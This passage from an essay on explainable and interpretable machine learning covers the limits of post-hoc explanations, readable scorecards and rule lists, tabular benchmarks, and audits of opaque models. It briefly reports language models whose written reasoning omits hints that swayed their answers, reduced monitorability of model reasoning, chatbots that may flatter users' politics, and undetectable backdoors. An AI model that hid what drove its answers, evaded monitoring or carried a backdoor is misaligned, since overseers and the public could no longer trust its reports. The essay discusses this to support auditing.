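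*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often, but two methods can agree and still miss the same shortcut. The paper treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. Someone who wants to hide a model's bias can also arrange for its explanations to look innocent.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Ribeiro and colleagues report some of the most encouraging evidence for explanations added afterwards. They deliberately trained a faulty model to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which only the wolves stood on snow. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. But the students had all taken a machine-learning course, and answering the same questions twice may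 have made them more suspicious.

Another of their experiments more closely resembles a real choice between models. One text model was 94% accurate on held-out messages and another was 89% accurate, but the first relied on names and email headers that would be useless elsewhere. On websites about the same subjects, the first model's accuracy fell to 57% and the second's to 69%. People without machine-learning expertise who saw explanations of both were good at picking the second model, although choosing by held-out accuracy would have favoured the first.

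These shortcuts were easy to recognise once a picture or list pointed to them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. Some models relied on a planted shortcut. The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible shortcuts.

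Some participants saw saliency maps and others saw the training pictures that had most influenced the output. A third group saw scores for how strongly the output depended on named concepts. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
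| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made the unwarned participants rate the faulty model a little lower, but a rating of 3 is only the middle of the scale. Participants clearly rejected the model only when they had both a warning and the concept scores. Seeing influential training pictures didn't help them distinguish faulty models from sound ones at all.

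In separate tests on X-rays, the saliency methods often highlighted a hospital tag even when the model didn't rely on it. They were also poor at revealing when a model relied on a blurred background. An engineer could therefore reject a sound model or approve a faulty one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares methods differently and argues that some may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. Even if they can, an engineer would still have to notice the sign and interpret it correctly.

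#### Experts at work

In one experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans without help, then with a model's prediction, then with a saliency map as well. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. The map raised it only to 88.5%, a further gain small enough to be chance, according to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*

Explanations are more worrying when the model gives bad advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, whose accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased model with explanations. The explanations did not help them recognise the bias, but they may not have caused the fall, since biased advice could lower accuracy by itself. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites a more direct test, an experiment on architectural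 styles in which incorrect explanations made people do worse both with the model's help and when they later worked alone.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also reports cases of over-reliance, particularly when clinicians found the explanations very reassuring or were short of time.

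*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a plausible reason for the mixed results. It re-analyses two experiments in which people worked with a model. Explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive writing but did little to help people judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations contained little useful information that people didn't already have. For instance, someone reading a hostile review learns nothing new about it from seeing an insult highlighted.

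The way a system presents its advice also matters. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared conventional explanations with an "evaluative" design for people reporting illegal online content. The evaluative design helps people weigh the evidence for different options instead of defending one recommendation. The AI's mistakes reduced people's accuracy less with this design, but people took longer. When the AI was right, the median time was 236 seconds with the evaluative design and 204 with conventional explanations. An agency that allows its staff only a minute per case is unlikely to get this benefit in accuracy.

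### Language models that write their own reasons

A language model can produce an explanation without any extra software. Asked to assess a job application, it may write several paragraphs of reasoning followed by a recommendation. The model generates this reasoning the same way it generates any other text, so it isn't necessarily a record of how the model reached the recommendation, even though it reads like one. Reasoning written before the recommendation can influence it, because the model uses that reasoning as input. But details in the application that the reasoning doesn't mention may influence the recommendation too.

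Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out a cause of its answer by adding a hint to the input that points to one answer. If the model switches to that answer and the reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning is incomplete. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran tests of this kind and found that reasoning models often used a hint without mentioning it. An employer could run a similar test by changing only the university on a set of CVs. If the recommendations changed but the written reasons still concerned only experience and skills, a rejected applicant would have received a misleading explanation.

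Developers also read models' reasoning to look for signs of bad behaviour. How well this works is called monitorability, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported that it was reduced in GPT-6 Astra. This makes it riskier to assume that reading a newer model's reasoning will reveal everything important, although the reasons the model gives for any particular decision may still be accurate.

Another approach is to study the numbers inside the network, as TCAV, the method behind the concept scores in the dog-breed experiment, does. A researcher supplies examples of a concept, such as stripes, and TCAV measures how much the network's output depends on the internal pattern for that concept. In the 2022 tests on X-rays, TCAV detected reliance on a hospital tag or a striped pattern when Adebayo and colleagues tested for those concepts, but it struggled to detect reliance on the blurred background even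 when they tested for it. When they left the planted shortcut out of the concepts they tested, the remaining scores didn't reveal the problem. TCAV did give fewer false alarms than saliency maps.

Researchers who study the internals of language models face a similar difficulty on a much larger scale. Finding an internal pattern that corresponds to an applicant's nationality shows that the model represents nationality, but not that the decision depends on it. Researchers can test whether it does by altering the pattern and seeing if the output changes. This can provide good evidence about one suspected cause, but nobody can yet use it to list everything that influenced a large model's decision.

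### What defenders can fairly claim

Post-hoc explanations may be most useful for finding faults for engineers to investigate, even if they don't make a black box transparent. LIME showed that Ribeiro and colleagues' text model used the word "Posting", which came from the message headers, as evidence that a message was about atheism. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. An engineer could confirm the problem by counting the messages, then remove the headers and train the model again. The explanation didn't have to be perfectly faithful, because the engineer could check what it suggested.

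Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models simple enough for them to know which words had affected each output, and LIME found more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence that LIME can work, but only on models that hardly needed it. For a deep neural network, nobody has an equivalent list to check LIME's explanations against. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if such a model is too irregular near the case being explained, there may be no simple explanation that is faithful to it.

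A counterfactual may be more useful to a person refused a service than a full description of the model. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* points out that counterfactuals can help people find errors in their data. An applicant who learns that she would have passed with no missed payments can check whether she ever missed one, without having to understand a neural network. Several counterfactuals would give her more to check.

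Rudin would answer that an interpretable model could give her the same information and also show her the actual rule. That reply is strong where such a model performs well enough. An organisation that keeps its black box can at least state which method produced an explanation, measure how often the explanation matches the model, and test any suggested cause by changing the input and running the model again. These steps are possible for an engineer but not for a claimant who has only a letter.

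## Models built to be readable, and the case for opaque ones

An interpretable model doesn't need a second program to explain it, because its calculation is the explanation for anyone who can follow it. Rudin argues that for many high-stakes decisions, interpretable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones, although many developers assume they must be. Whether she is right depends on the kind of interpretable model and the kind of data.

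### Three kinds of readable model

#### Scorecards

A scorecard gives a case points for a few facts and adds them up. In an invented example, a benefits office uses this one to choose claims to check:

| Fact about the claim | Points |
|---|---|
| Income changed in the past three months | +2 |
| Two or more earlier overpayments | +3 |
| Landlord has confirmed the rent | −2 |

The office checks any claim with 3 points or more. A claimant whose income has changed, who has two overpayments on file and whose landlord has confirmed the rent scores 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, so the office checks her claim. If one of the overpayments is a clerical mistake, her correct score is 0. She can work this out on paper and show the office that the mistake caused the check.

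Scorecards are much older than machine learning. Rudin describes one from 1928 that gave prisoners points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant" to predict whether they would violate parole. Anyone who read the scorecard could see that it was prejudiced.

Doctors have written hundreds of scorecards by hand. RiskSLIM, a program that Rudin helped develop, chooses the points from data instead. It looks for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that minimise

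average log loss + λ × (number of inputs with non-zero points).

The log loss is a penalty that grows when the scorecard gives a low probability to what actually happened. The developer uses λ to set how much accuracy to give up for a shorter card. With 20 possible inputs, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ ways to assign the points, but RiskSLIM can find the best or nearly the best one in a few minutes if the number of inputs is moderate. Developers can also round the weights of a logistic regression, which is easier but tends to produce a less accurate card.

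#### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules, read from the top until one fits. Rudin's three rules for predicting another arrest are an example. The first rule covers men aged 18 to 20, so the list predicts an arrest for a 20-year-old man with no earlier offences. When he turns 21, he no longer meets any of the rules, and the prediction changes to no arrest. The age cutoff is crude, but his lawyer could point that out in court.

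The program that found these rules is CORELS, which Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe. It minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS rules out large groups of lists at once. Suppose the best complete list so far has a total of 0.34, and the first two rules of another list already misclassify enough people to bring its total to 0.35. Later rules can't undo those mistakes, because the first matching rule always decides. CORELS can therefore discard every list that starts with those two rules. Once it has checked or discarded every list, it has proved that no better one exists. The proof covers only the training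 data and the conditions that the developer let CORELS combine, so another list might still do better on new cases.

#### Additive models

An additive model uses a curve for each input instead of a fixed number of points:

score = constant + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + a few terms of the form *f*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*).

Each *f* with one input is a line on a graph, and each *f* with two is a grid of values. Suppose a bank uses such a model to block suspicious card payments. For one payment, a member of staff looks up each value on its graph:

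| Part of the model | This payment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −6.0 |
| Amount | £900 | +1.2 |
| Time | 3 a.m. | +0.8 |
| Distance from the last payment | 2,000 miles | +2.5 |
| Amount and type of shop together | £900, electronics | +0.5 |
| Total | | −1.0 |

The formula 1 / (1 + *e*^−score) turns the total into a probability of fraud, which is 27% for this payment. If the bank blocks payments above 20%, it blocks this one. A customer who had told the bank she was travelling could ask it to ignore the distance. Her score would then be −3.5, a probability of about 3%. Subtracting the contribution gives the right answer because the model calculates the score by adding the contributions, whereas she could not be sure of the result if she subtracted a Shapley value.

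The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Amsterdam used for Smart Check, is an additive model. Rudin complained that the standard toolkits at the time offered little for building readable models. EBM now comes in a free package, InterpretML, according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025).

Additive models are harder to read than the other two kinds. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) says they have only "partial interpretability". An additive model with Rotterdam's 315 inputs would need 315 graphs, and few caseworkers would look at them all.

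### Rudin's claim

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. She limits this claim to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age, income or number of missed payments. With such data, she says, complex models and much simpler ones often don't differ significantly in accuracy once the developer has prepared the data well.

The belief that models lose accuracy as they become easier to explain has sometimes rested on little evidence. Rudin reproduces a chart showing this smooth decline from a funding announcement by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The chart has no data plotted on it and no units on its axes.

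Rudin's own evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, where the methods differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The analysts gained more by reading their models, finding faults in the records and reprocessing the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the explained black boxes.

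She also writes that she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. Her experience is some evidence for this, since she has worked on medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance. But a researcher who specialises in readable models will tend to work on problems that suit such models.

### COMPAS and the parole case

COMPAS, the commercial risk score that judges could consider at sentencing after the Loomis case in Wisconsin, became the main test of this claim. Angelino and colleagues trained CORELS on defendants' records from Broward County, Florida, and compared its rule lists with COMPAS over ten rounds of testing. The lists averaged 66.5% accuracy and COMPAS averaged 66.0%. Both had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones.

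COMPAS draws on a 137-item questionnaire, while the CORELS rule list uses only age, sex and the number of earlier offences, yet COMPAS was no more accurate in this county. The comparison favours CORELS a little, because it learned its rules from the same county's records. Both methods were wrong about one defendant in three. More complex methods such as random forests, which average many decision trees, did no better than the rule lists. The records probably don't contain enough information for anyone to predict arrests well.

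COMPAS is opaque only because its owner keeps it secret. According to its documentation, it is a weighted sum that a person could follow. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to check this description from outside. If the score fell in a straight line with age, as the documentation implies, the lowest scores at each age should also lie on a straight line. Instead they lay on a curve, with each extra year lowering the raw score by an estimated 0.056 up to the age of 33, but by only 0.021 after 50. The researchers can't confirm this without the company's formula. Dozens of researchers and journalists had already argued about COMPAS without noticing this possible error in its basic description.

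Secrecy did more direct harm to Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner whose parole board denied him parole after someone entered wrong data for his COMPAS score. He noticed the error only after the decision. He could see his answers on the form but could not show that the wrong one had changed his score, because the company would not reveal how it calculated scores. Rudin and colleagues conclude that letting people see their data is not enough.

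A readable model does not prevent typing errors. In California, someone entered far too low a number for a defendant's criminal history into a simple, published scoring system. The defendant went free before trial and murdered a bystander. But a short form gives people fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 75% of 137-item forms will contain an error, compared with 3% of three-item forms. Rudin and colleagues overstate the problem when they suggest that this rate could put several errors on almost every long form. Only about 40% would have more than one.

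### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Rudin has a theory about why simple models often do well. When data is limited, many different models can come close to the best accuracy on it. She calls the set of all such models the *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied, she argues, it probably includes a model simple enough to read.

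The first step is well supported, since D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing when they trained 50 equally accurate versions of an image network. The second step is less certain, because none of those 50 networks was readable. Rudin says she suspects it is true, and notes that very different methods often perform about equally well on the same data.

The theory fits COMPAS well. When chance plays a large part in an outcome, all the methods soon reach the same low limit on accuracy, and even a three-rule list can reach it. A simple model will leave out something that matters if the outcome depends closely on many details.

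When there are many good models, an agency can also ask for other qualities, such as fairness. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) searched for rule lists on the COMPAS data that met different limits on unfairness. The lists printed in the paper were right between 58% and 65% of the time, so some limits reduced accuracy much more than others. A legislature could read the lists side by side and debate how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

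### What newer benchmarks show

Most fraud and credit scores use tabular data, with a row for each case and a column for each fact. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, went through 1,053 datasets that researchers had used to compare methods for such data and kept only 51 as realistic tests. For each method and dataset, they calculate how much of the error would disappear if the user switched to the best method:

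(error − best error) / error.

For yes-or-no predictions, the error is 1 minus the AUC. TabArena also rates methods like chess players, by how often one beats another.

The strongest methods are now pretrained tabular models, which are neural networks that have already learned from a huge number of tables, mostly artificial ones. A user gives the network past cases with known outcomes along with the new cases, and it predicts the new outcomes without further training. In one way it is even more opaque than an ordinary neural network, because it never produces a rule fitted to the user's own records.

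Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the TabArena results from late October 2026. The middle column below follows from the ratings:

| Method | Datasets on which it should beat EBM | Average share of its error that the best method would remove |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 18% | 33.8% |
| EBM (additive model) | – | 20.6% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 71% | 17.1% |
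| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | 97% | 7.6% |
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 98% | 4.4% |

By a rough calculation from these averages, switching from EBM to LightGBM would reduce the error by about 4%, and switching to Kumo-Tabular would reduce it by about 17%. The first three rows combine several tuned versions of each method, which makes even EBM harder to read. With its default settings, EBM's figure is 22.2%.

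This is worse for Rudin's claim than the evidence a year earlier, when the first edition of TabArena put the figure for EBM at 14.4%. The figure has risen mainly because EBM's competitors have improved. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that every method in the top ten was either a pretrained model or a heavily optimised system that combines and tunes models automatically. The paper comes from Prior Labs, which develops one of those models, TabPFN, and Frank Hutter, one of TabArena's creators, also belongs to the company. But the October leaderboard ranks several rival models above TabPFN-3.5, so it doesn't obviously favour Prior Labs.

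An average can hide a lot, however. These are some of the individual results from the 2025 edition:

| What the model predicts | EBM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a borrower will fall seriously behind (AUC) | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Whether a customer is a good one (AUC) | 0.751 | 0.748 |
| Whether a worker wants to change jobs (AUC) | 0.801 | 0.805 |
| Whether an Android app is malware (AUC) | 0.985 | 0.987 |
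| How much noise an aircraft wing section makes (error, lower is better) | 1.935 | 1.074 |

On the first four, the gaps are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, but on the last, the best method has 44% less error than EBM. This roughly fits the Rashomon argument, since borrowers are much less predictable than air flowing over a wing. The newest pretrained models may have widened some of the small gaps since then.

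A separate comparison found little difference between EBM and LightGBM. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.919 for EBM and 0.917 for LightGBM on 40 datasets. But 16 of the datasets appear to be artificial, and EBM did especially well on those. On the other 24, the averages work out at about 0.908 for EBM and 0.909 for LightGBM. The paper's own models, which are more compact than EBM, scored about 0.6 to 1.4 points below the leaders on the full set. So an agency that wants a model short enough to print in a letter may lose some predictive performance, even where an additive model such as EBM would lose none.

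TabArena leaves out data that change over time, and it tests models on randomly chosen cases from the same dataset. Its scores therefore can't show which kind of model would work better on new types of fraud, or whether a model relies on something like the asthma rule. An agency also can't use them to determine how large the gap would be on its own records. Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black box should have to publish the accuracy of readable alternatives for the same task. That seems a modest demand, because a developer can train an EBM on the same file in an afternoon.

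### Images, speech and free text

Rudin's claim is weakest when the inputs have no meaning on their own. A photograph is a grid of brightness values, and a scorecard that gave points for individual pixels wouldn't help anyone understand a decision. Sound recordings have the same problem, since they consist of thousands of measurements per second. Individual words do have meaning, and SpamBayes showed that a filter can give each one a readable score. But such a filter doesn't use word order, so it misses much of what a sentence means.

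To make image networks more readable, Rudin and her colleagues have built some that compare parts of a photograph with parts of their training pictures. One that identifies birds might match the head to the head of one clay-coloured sparrow and the throat to that of another, then add up the similarity scores. These comparisons are part of the network's actual calculation, unlike a saliency map. Rudin says the networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. But the network also learns what counts as similar, and nobody can read that part. A user can see that it matched two heads, but not whether it compared their shape, their colour or the blurred background.

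Readable models can also use information from free text. The New York grid project had many written repair tickets, and its most accurate models were short ones with meaningful inputs that analysts had developed over several rounds. An agency could similarly turn a claimant's letter into a few named facts and enter them in a scorecard. If a language model extracts the facts, that step is opaque, but a person can check each fact against the letter.

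Face matching, spam filtering and the guard models on chatbots all depend on data like these, so the black boxes behind many wrongful lockouts can't simply be replaced with rule lists.

### The case for opaque models

The main argument for opaque models is that their extra accuracy can save lives. The philosopher Alex John London makes this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium steadies people's moods. They prescribed both because patients got better. London thinks medicine should treat models the same way, by carefully testing their accuracy for a particular use. A rule banning unexplained models could deny patients a better diagnosis.

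This is a good argument for opaque models that have passed the same kind of test as a drug. Researchers test a drug by checking whether patients who get it do better than patients who don't. Most models have only passed a test on held-out data, and a pneumonia model that would send asthmatics home can do very well on that. A drug is also chemically the same in every hospital, while Epic's first sepsis model was much less accurate at some hospitals than at others. Benefit claimants also can't refuse to be scored the way patients can usually refuse a drug.

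The argument also assumes that the opaque model is more accurate. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality readings from BreezoMeter, whose secret machine-learning model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding their cars covered in ash. Rudin points out that the government's free, well-tested index would have given a reliable answer.

Defenders of black boxes also say that human judgement is opaque. A judge may not know why one defendant seems more dangerous than another, and Amsterdam's caseworkers turned out to have a bias that nobody had measured before. An opaque model gives the same answer every time it is run on the same case, and a researcher can test it on 10,000 cases, which is more than a caseworker would agree to review. This is a strong reason to prefer a well-tested model to an untested official, but it doesn't favour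 opaque models over readable ones, which have the same advantages.

Opacity also makes it harder for people to work with a model. COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current charge is, so a man charged with kidnapping who had no earlier offences received the lowest possible score. Judges are supposed to allow for the charge themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. They would see immediately from a scorecard that the
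 charge wasn't counted.

DWP justifies secrecy partly by saying that fraudsters would exploit a published model, and this worry is harder to dismiss. Rudin replies that if people can cheat a published score, the score was probably badly designed. A good credit score, for example, should improve only when someone becomes a better borrower. She supports this with an argument about product ratings but doesn't measure how much cheating occurs.

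Her reply works for inputs that people can't easily fake. People can't lower their score under the three arrest rules by lying about their age if the court has their birth certificate. Her reply works badly for an input that merely accompanies fraud, such as a recent change of phone number, because a fraudster can avoid detection by keeping the old number. Attackers could exploit the published SpamBayes formula too. Some secrecy is therefore reasonable in fraud and security work. But an agency can keep its exact threshold private and still tell a claimant which facts counted against her, or show the whole model to a court.

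Finally, companies need a reason to invest. If anyone could copy a three-rule model, nobody could charge for each prediction. Rudin accepts that an overly broad government ban on unnecessary black boxes could drive some firms away. She suggests that governments pay a developer a lump sum and publish the model. For criminal justice, she and her colleagues argue that university researchers would build the models for free, as they already have. Free work seems less likely for a hospital system that needs constant maintenance.

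### Do people decide better with a readable model?

The debate about accuracy leaves out the people who use the models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The researchers varied whether the model used few inputs or many, and whether participants could see its weights. All versions gave the same predictions, so any difference in how participants responded came from how the researchers presented the model.

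Participants who saw a model with few inputs and visible weights were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see the weights were less likely to notice and correct it. The researchers think the extra detail distracted them.

This is a warning to any agency that expects a busy caseworker to catch errors just because the scorecard is on the screen. Flagging unusual cases for a closer look may do more good. But the participants were quickly guessing property prices and had nothing at stake. None had days to study a single case, or as strong a reason as Rodríguez had to find out whether one wrong answer had changed the score.

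## What testing and audits can establish about an opaque model

If people often miss a model's mistakes even when they can read it, careful testing may protect the public better than readability does. London's case for opaque models in medicine relies on this argument. How much a test can establish depends partly on what the model's owner lets the tester see.

### What an auditor gets to see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe four kinds of access:

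| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input the auditor sends | Measure errors on test cases and see what changing an input does |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | Search faster for inputs that cause failures |
| White-box | All the fitted values, and the freedom to retrain the model | Run the strongest searches for failures and study the model's internal patterns |
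| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Find faults in the data, the labels and the design |

An auditor may have outside-the-box access, such as documentation of how a model was developed, without access to the model itself. This can be more useful than model access for finding some faults. For example, someone who knew that the hospital model in Obermeyer's study used cost as its label could have suspected the problem without running the model.

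An auditor with black-box access can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. The auditor also can't test a chatbot's filter separately from the chatbot, so a good result may come from either. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage of white-box access with a chatbot that may flatter its users' political views. An auditor who sees only outputs can try many conversations and report that none looked biased. With access to the model's internals, the auditor can also check whether they contain information about the user's politics. If no program could tell conservative users from liberal ones using those internals, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats them alike. The researchers acknowledge that such methods are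 still imperfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for any audit. Such testing works on every kind of model, and its results come from the real system, whereas documents can be wrong about what a system does, as the documentation for COMPAS may have been. These are good reasons to require black-box access, but not to limit an audit to it.

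After something goes wrong, a regulator typically has only black-box access unless the model's owner cooperates, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). A company that uses another firm's model typically has grey-box access, so it may be unable to investigate its own system fully. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported in January that outside access to the most advanced AI models depended on the developer's discretion and was often limited to queries. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests matching access to risk, with black-box access for a minor update and grey-box access for a large jump in capability.

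Owners worry that an auditor will leak the model. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues suggest, among other measures, that auditors could work at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors do at power plants, or write their tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. Amsterdam's arrangement with the journalists was similar. Such precautions weaken the argument that a fraud model is too sensitive for outsiders to examine.

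Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. Because the IMA examined the Advances model confidentially, readers can't judge how thorough the examination was.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a model makes no errors on *n* randomly chosen cases. Its true error rate, *p*, could still be above zero, because the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual way to express the remaining doubt is a 95% upper bound, the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving

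(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 10,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.03%. That sounds excellent, though a service with 2 million genuine logins a month could still refuse 600 of them. The larger problem is that the bound applies to the average user. Smaller groups contribute fewer trials, so the same test proves much less about them:

| Group's share of all cases | Clean trials from the group | 95% upper bound on the group's error rate |
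|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 26% |

For a group that makes up 1% of users, the test can't rule out an error rate a hundred times the overall bound. The tester would need about a million random trials to bring that group's bound down to 0.03%, or 10,000 trials with people recruited from the group. Recruiting is far cheaper, but it only works for groups the tester has thought of.

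A model that refused one in every 10,000 users on every attempt would still have a 37% chance of passing this test. Among 2 million users, that would leave 200 people with no access.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If 100 volunteers each log in 100 times, the tester has 10,000 trials but only 100 faces. Even if all the volunteers get in, as many as 3% of the population might be unable to log in. And the tester needs to know the right answer in each case, which is easy when volunteers log in under their own names, but in fraud screening someone has to investigate the claim first.

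### Inputs that an attacker chooses

Random testing shows very little about how a model handles attacks, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random. In the earlier example of a model that screens photographs, a tester could try a million random pixel changes, see no failures, and report an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate, even though an attacker who knew the weights could get the photograph blocked every time.

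White-box access lets an auditor look for these inputs the way a well-informed attacker would. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were private, came from methods that used the weights of open models. An auditor who only sends queries may therefore underestimate what an attacker could do. Even a thorough search that finds no weaknesses doesn't prove that the model has none.

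Backdoors set a stricter limit on what testing can establish. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant some kinds of backdoor that no feasible test will detect. An agency that buys a model from a vendor it doesn't trust therefore can't rule out a backdoor by testing the model, though the proof doesn't show that such backdoors are common.

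### Tests that look for hidden failures

A tester can learn much more from the same number of trials by designing them around a particular fault. One of the most useful tests is to change one input at a time, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's model. It works with black-box access, and the tester doesn't need to know whether anyone committed fraud, because the test compares two scores for the same claim. If changing the recorded nationality on 1,000 random claims alters no decisions, it would probably alter fewer than 0.3% of decisions on similar claims. This test misses bias that comes through details correlated with the changed input, so the tester also needs to compare real groups.

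Testing at a new site catches a different kind of fault. No test at a single hospital could have revealed how unevenly the first Epic sepsis model performed across hospitals. An agency could test its model at an office with a different mix of claimants, or on claims from a later year. It should choose a site for its differences from the original, because the test won't expose a shortcut that works at both.

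In a shadow run, the model scores live cases but nobody acts on the scores. The original sepsis model ran this way in Wong's study. Because the run uses the real mix of cases, an agency can see how many people its threshold would flag before any of them receives a letter. A few weeks of this might have shown Amsterdam that its threshold was too low.

Shadow running works best when the outcome becomes known without the model's help, as when a hospital patient develops sepsis. Benefit fraud usually stays hidden unless somebody investigates, so an agency that runs a fraud model in shadow also has to decide which claims to check. If it checks only the claims the model flags, it learns how many flags were wrong but nothing about the fraud the model missed.

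### Cases the model never flagged

The same problem continues after launch. In the invented example at the start, the model caught 2,400 faulty claims and missed 600. The missed claims were among 92,750 that the agency paid without checking, and nothing in the agency's records distinguishes them from honest claims.

If the agency later retrains the model on these records and treats paid claims as honest, the model will learn from 600 wrong labels. If most of the missed fraud involved stolen identities, the new model would learn to treat such claims as honest and flag even fewer of them. Groups that the old model flagged heavily would account for most of the known fraud, which would seem to justify flagging them again. Because the agency would count missed fraud as honest claims, its figures could improve each year even as the model got worse.

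Random checks of unflagged claims break this cycle. If officials checked 1,000 of the 92,750, they would expect to find about six faulty ones. If they found six, the agency could estimate that the model had missed between about 200 and 1,200 faulty claims, and so had caught between 66% and 92% of all faulty claims. The range is wide, but without the checks the agency would have no estimate. Officials would also bother about 994 people whose claims were sound, so the checks should be as light as possible.

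DWP runs checks of this kind. It mixes a control group in with the Advances model's referrals, and that group includes random requests that the model scored as low risk. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) reports this from the department's replies to information requests. Including these requests is better practice than Rotterdam's or Amsterdam's training data reflected, and few agencies are known to do it.

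DWP's account of the results is hard to follow. DWP combines the low-risk sample "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk requests, then compares the model's flags with the combined sample to claim that the model is 2.9 times more effective. If the combined sample is half low-risk and half high-risk, and DWP made no further adjustment, that figure is impossible. Even if officials found no fraud in the low-risk half, the fraud rate in the combined sample would be half the rate in the high-risk group, so the ratio could be at most 2.

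DWP may have weighted the two halves to match their real shares of requests, or it may have sampled the same fraction of each group. Either could make 2.9 correct, but the assessment doesn't explain which DWP did. It also doesn't report how much fraud officials found among the low-risk requests, which outsiders would need to estimate how much the model misses.

### Counting false positives by group

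An overall false positive rate can stay low while one group's rate climbs, so an agency has to count wrong flags separately for each group. DWP calls a difference "notable" when one group's rate is less than 0.8 times or more than 1.25 times the comparison group's. A fixed rule stops officials from deciding afterwards which gaps matter. But DWP publishes only the ratios, so nobody outside the department can work out how many honest people the model delayed. The referral ratio of 2.8 for claimants aged 55 to 65 could mean referral rates of 2.8% for them and 1% for the comparison group, or 28% and 10%.

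Monitoring also has to lead to action. According to DWP's public record, the department retrains the model if its performance drops significantly or if a fairness assessment finds disparities. When an assessment covers a whole year, a fault that appears in April could affect claimants for many months before the analysis reveals it.

False rejections by identity checks are harder to count. A genuine user who gives up after three failed attempts leaves the same record as an impostor who does so. A service that assumes everyone it refused was an impostor will report no false rejections. It could find some of its false rejections by contacting a random sample of the people it refused and offering them another way to prove who they are.

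### What public bodies publish

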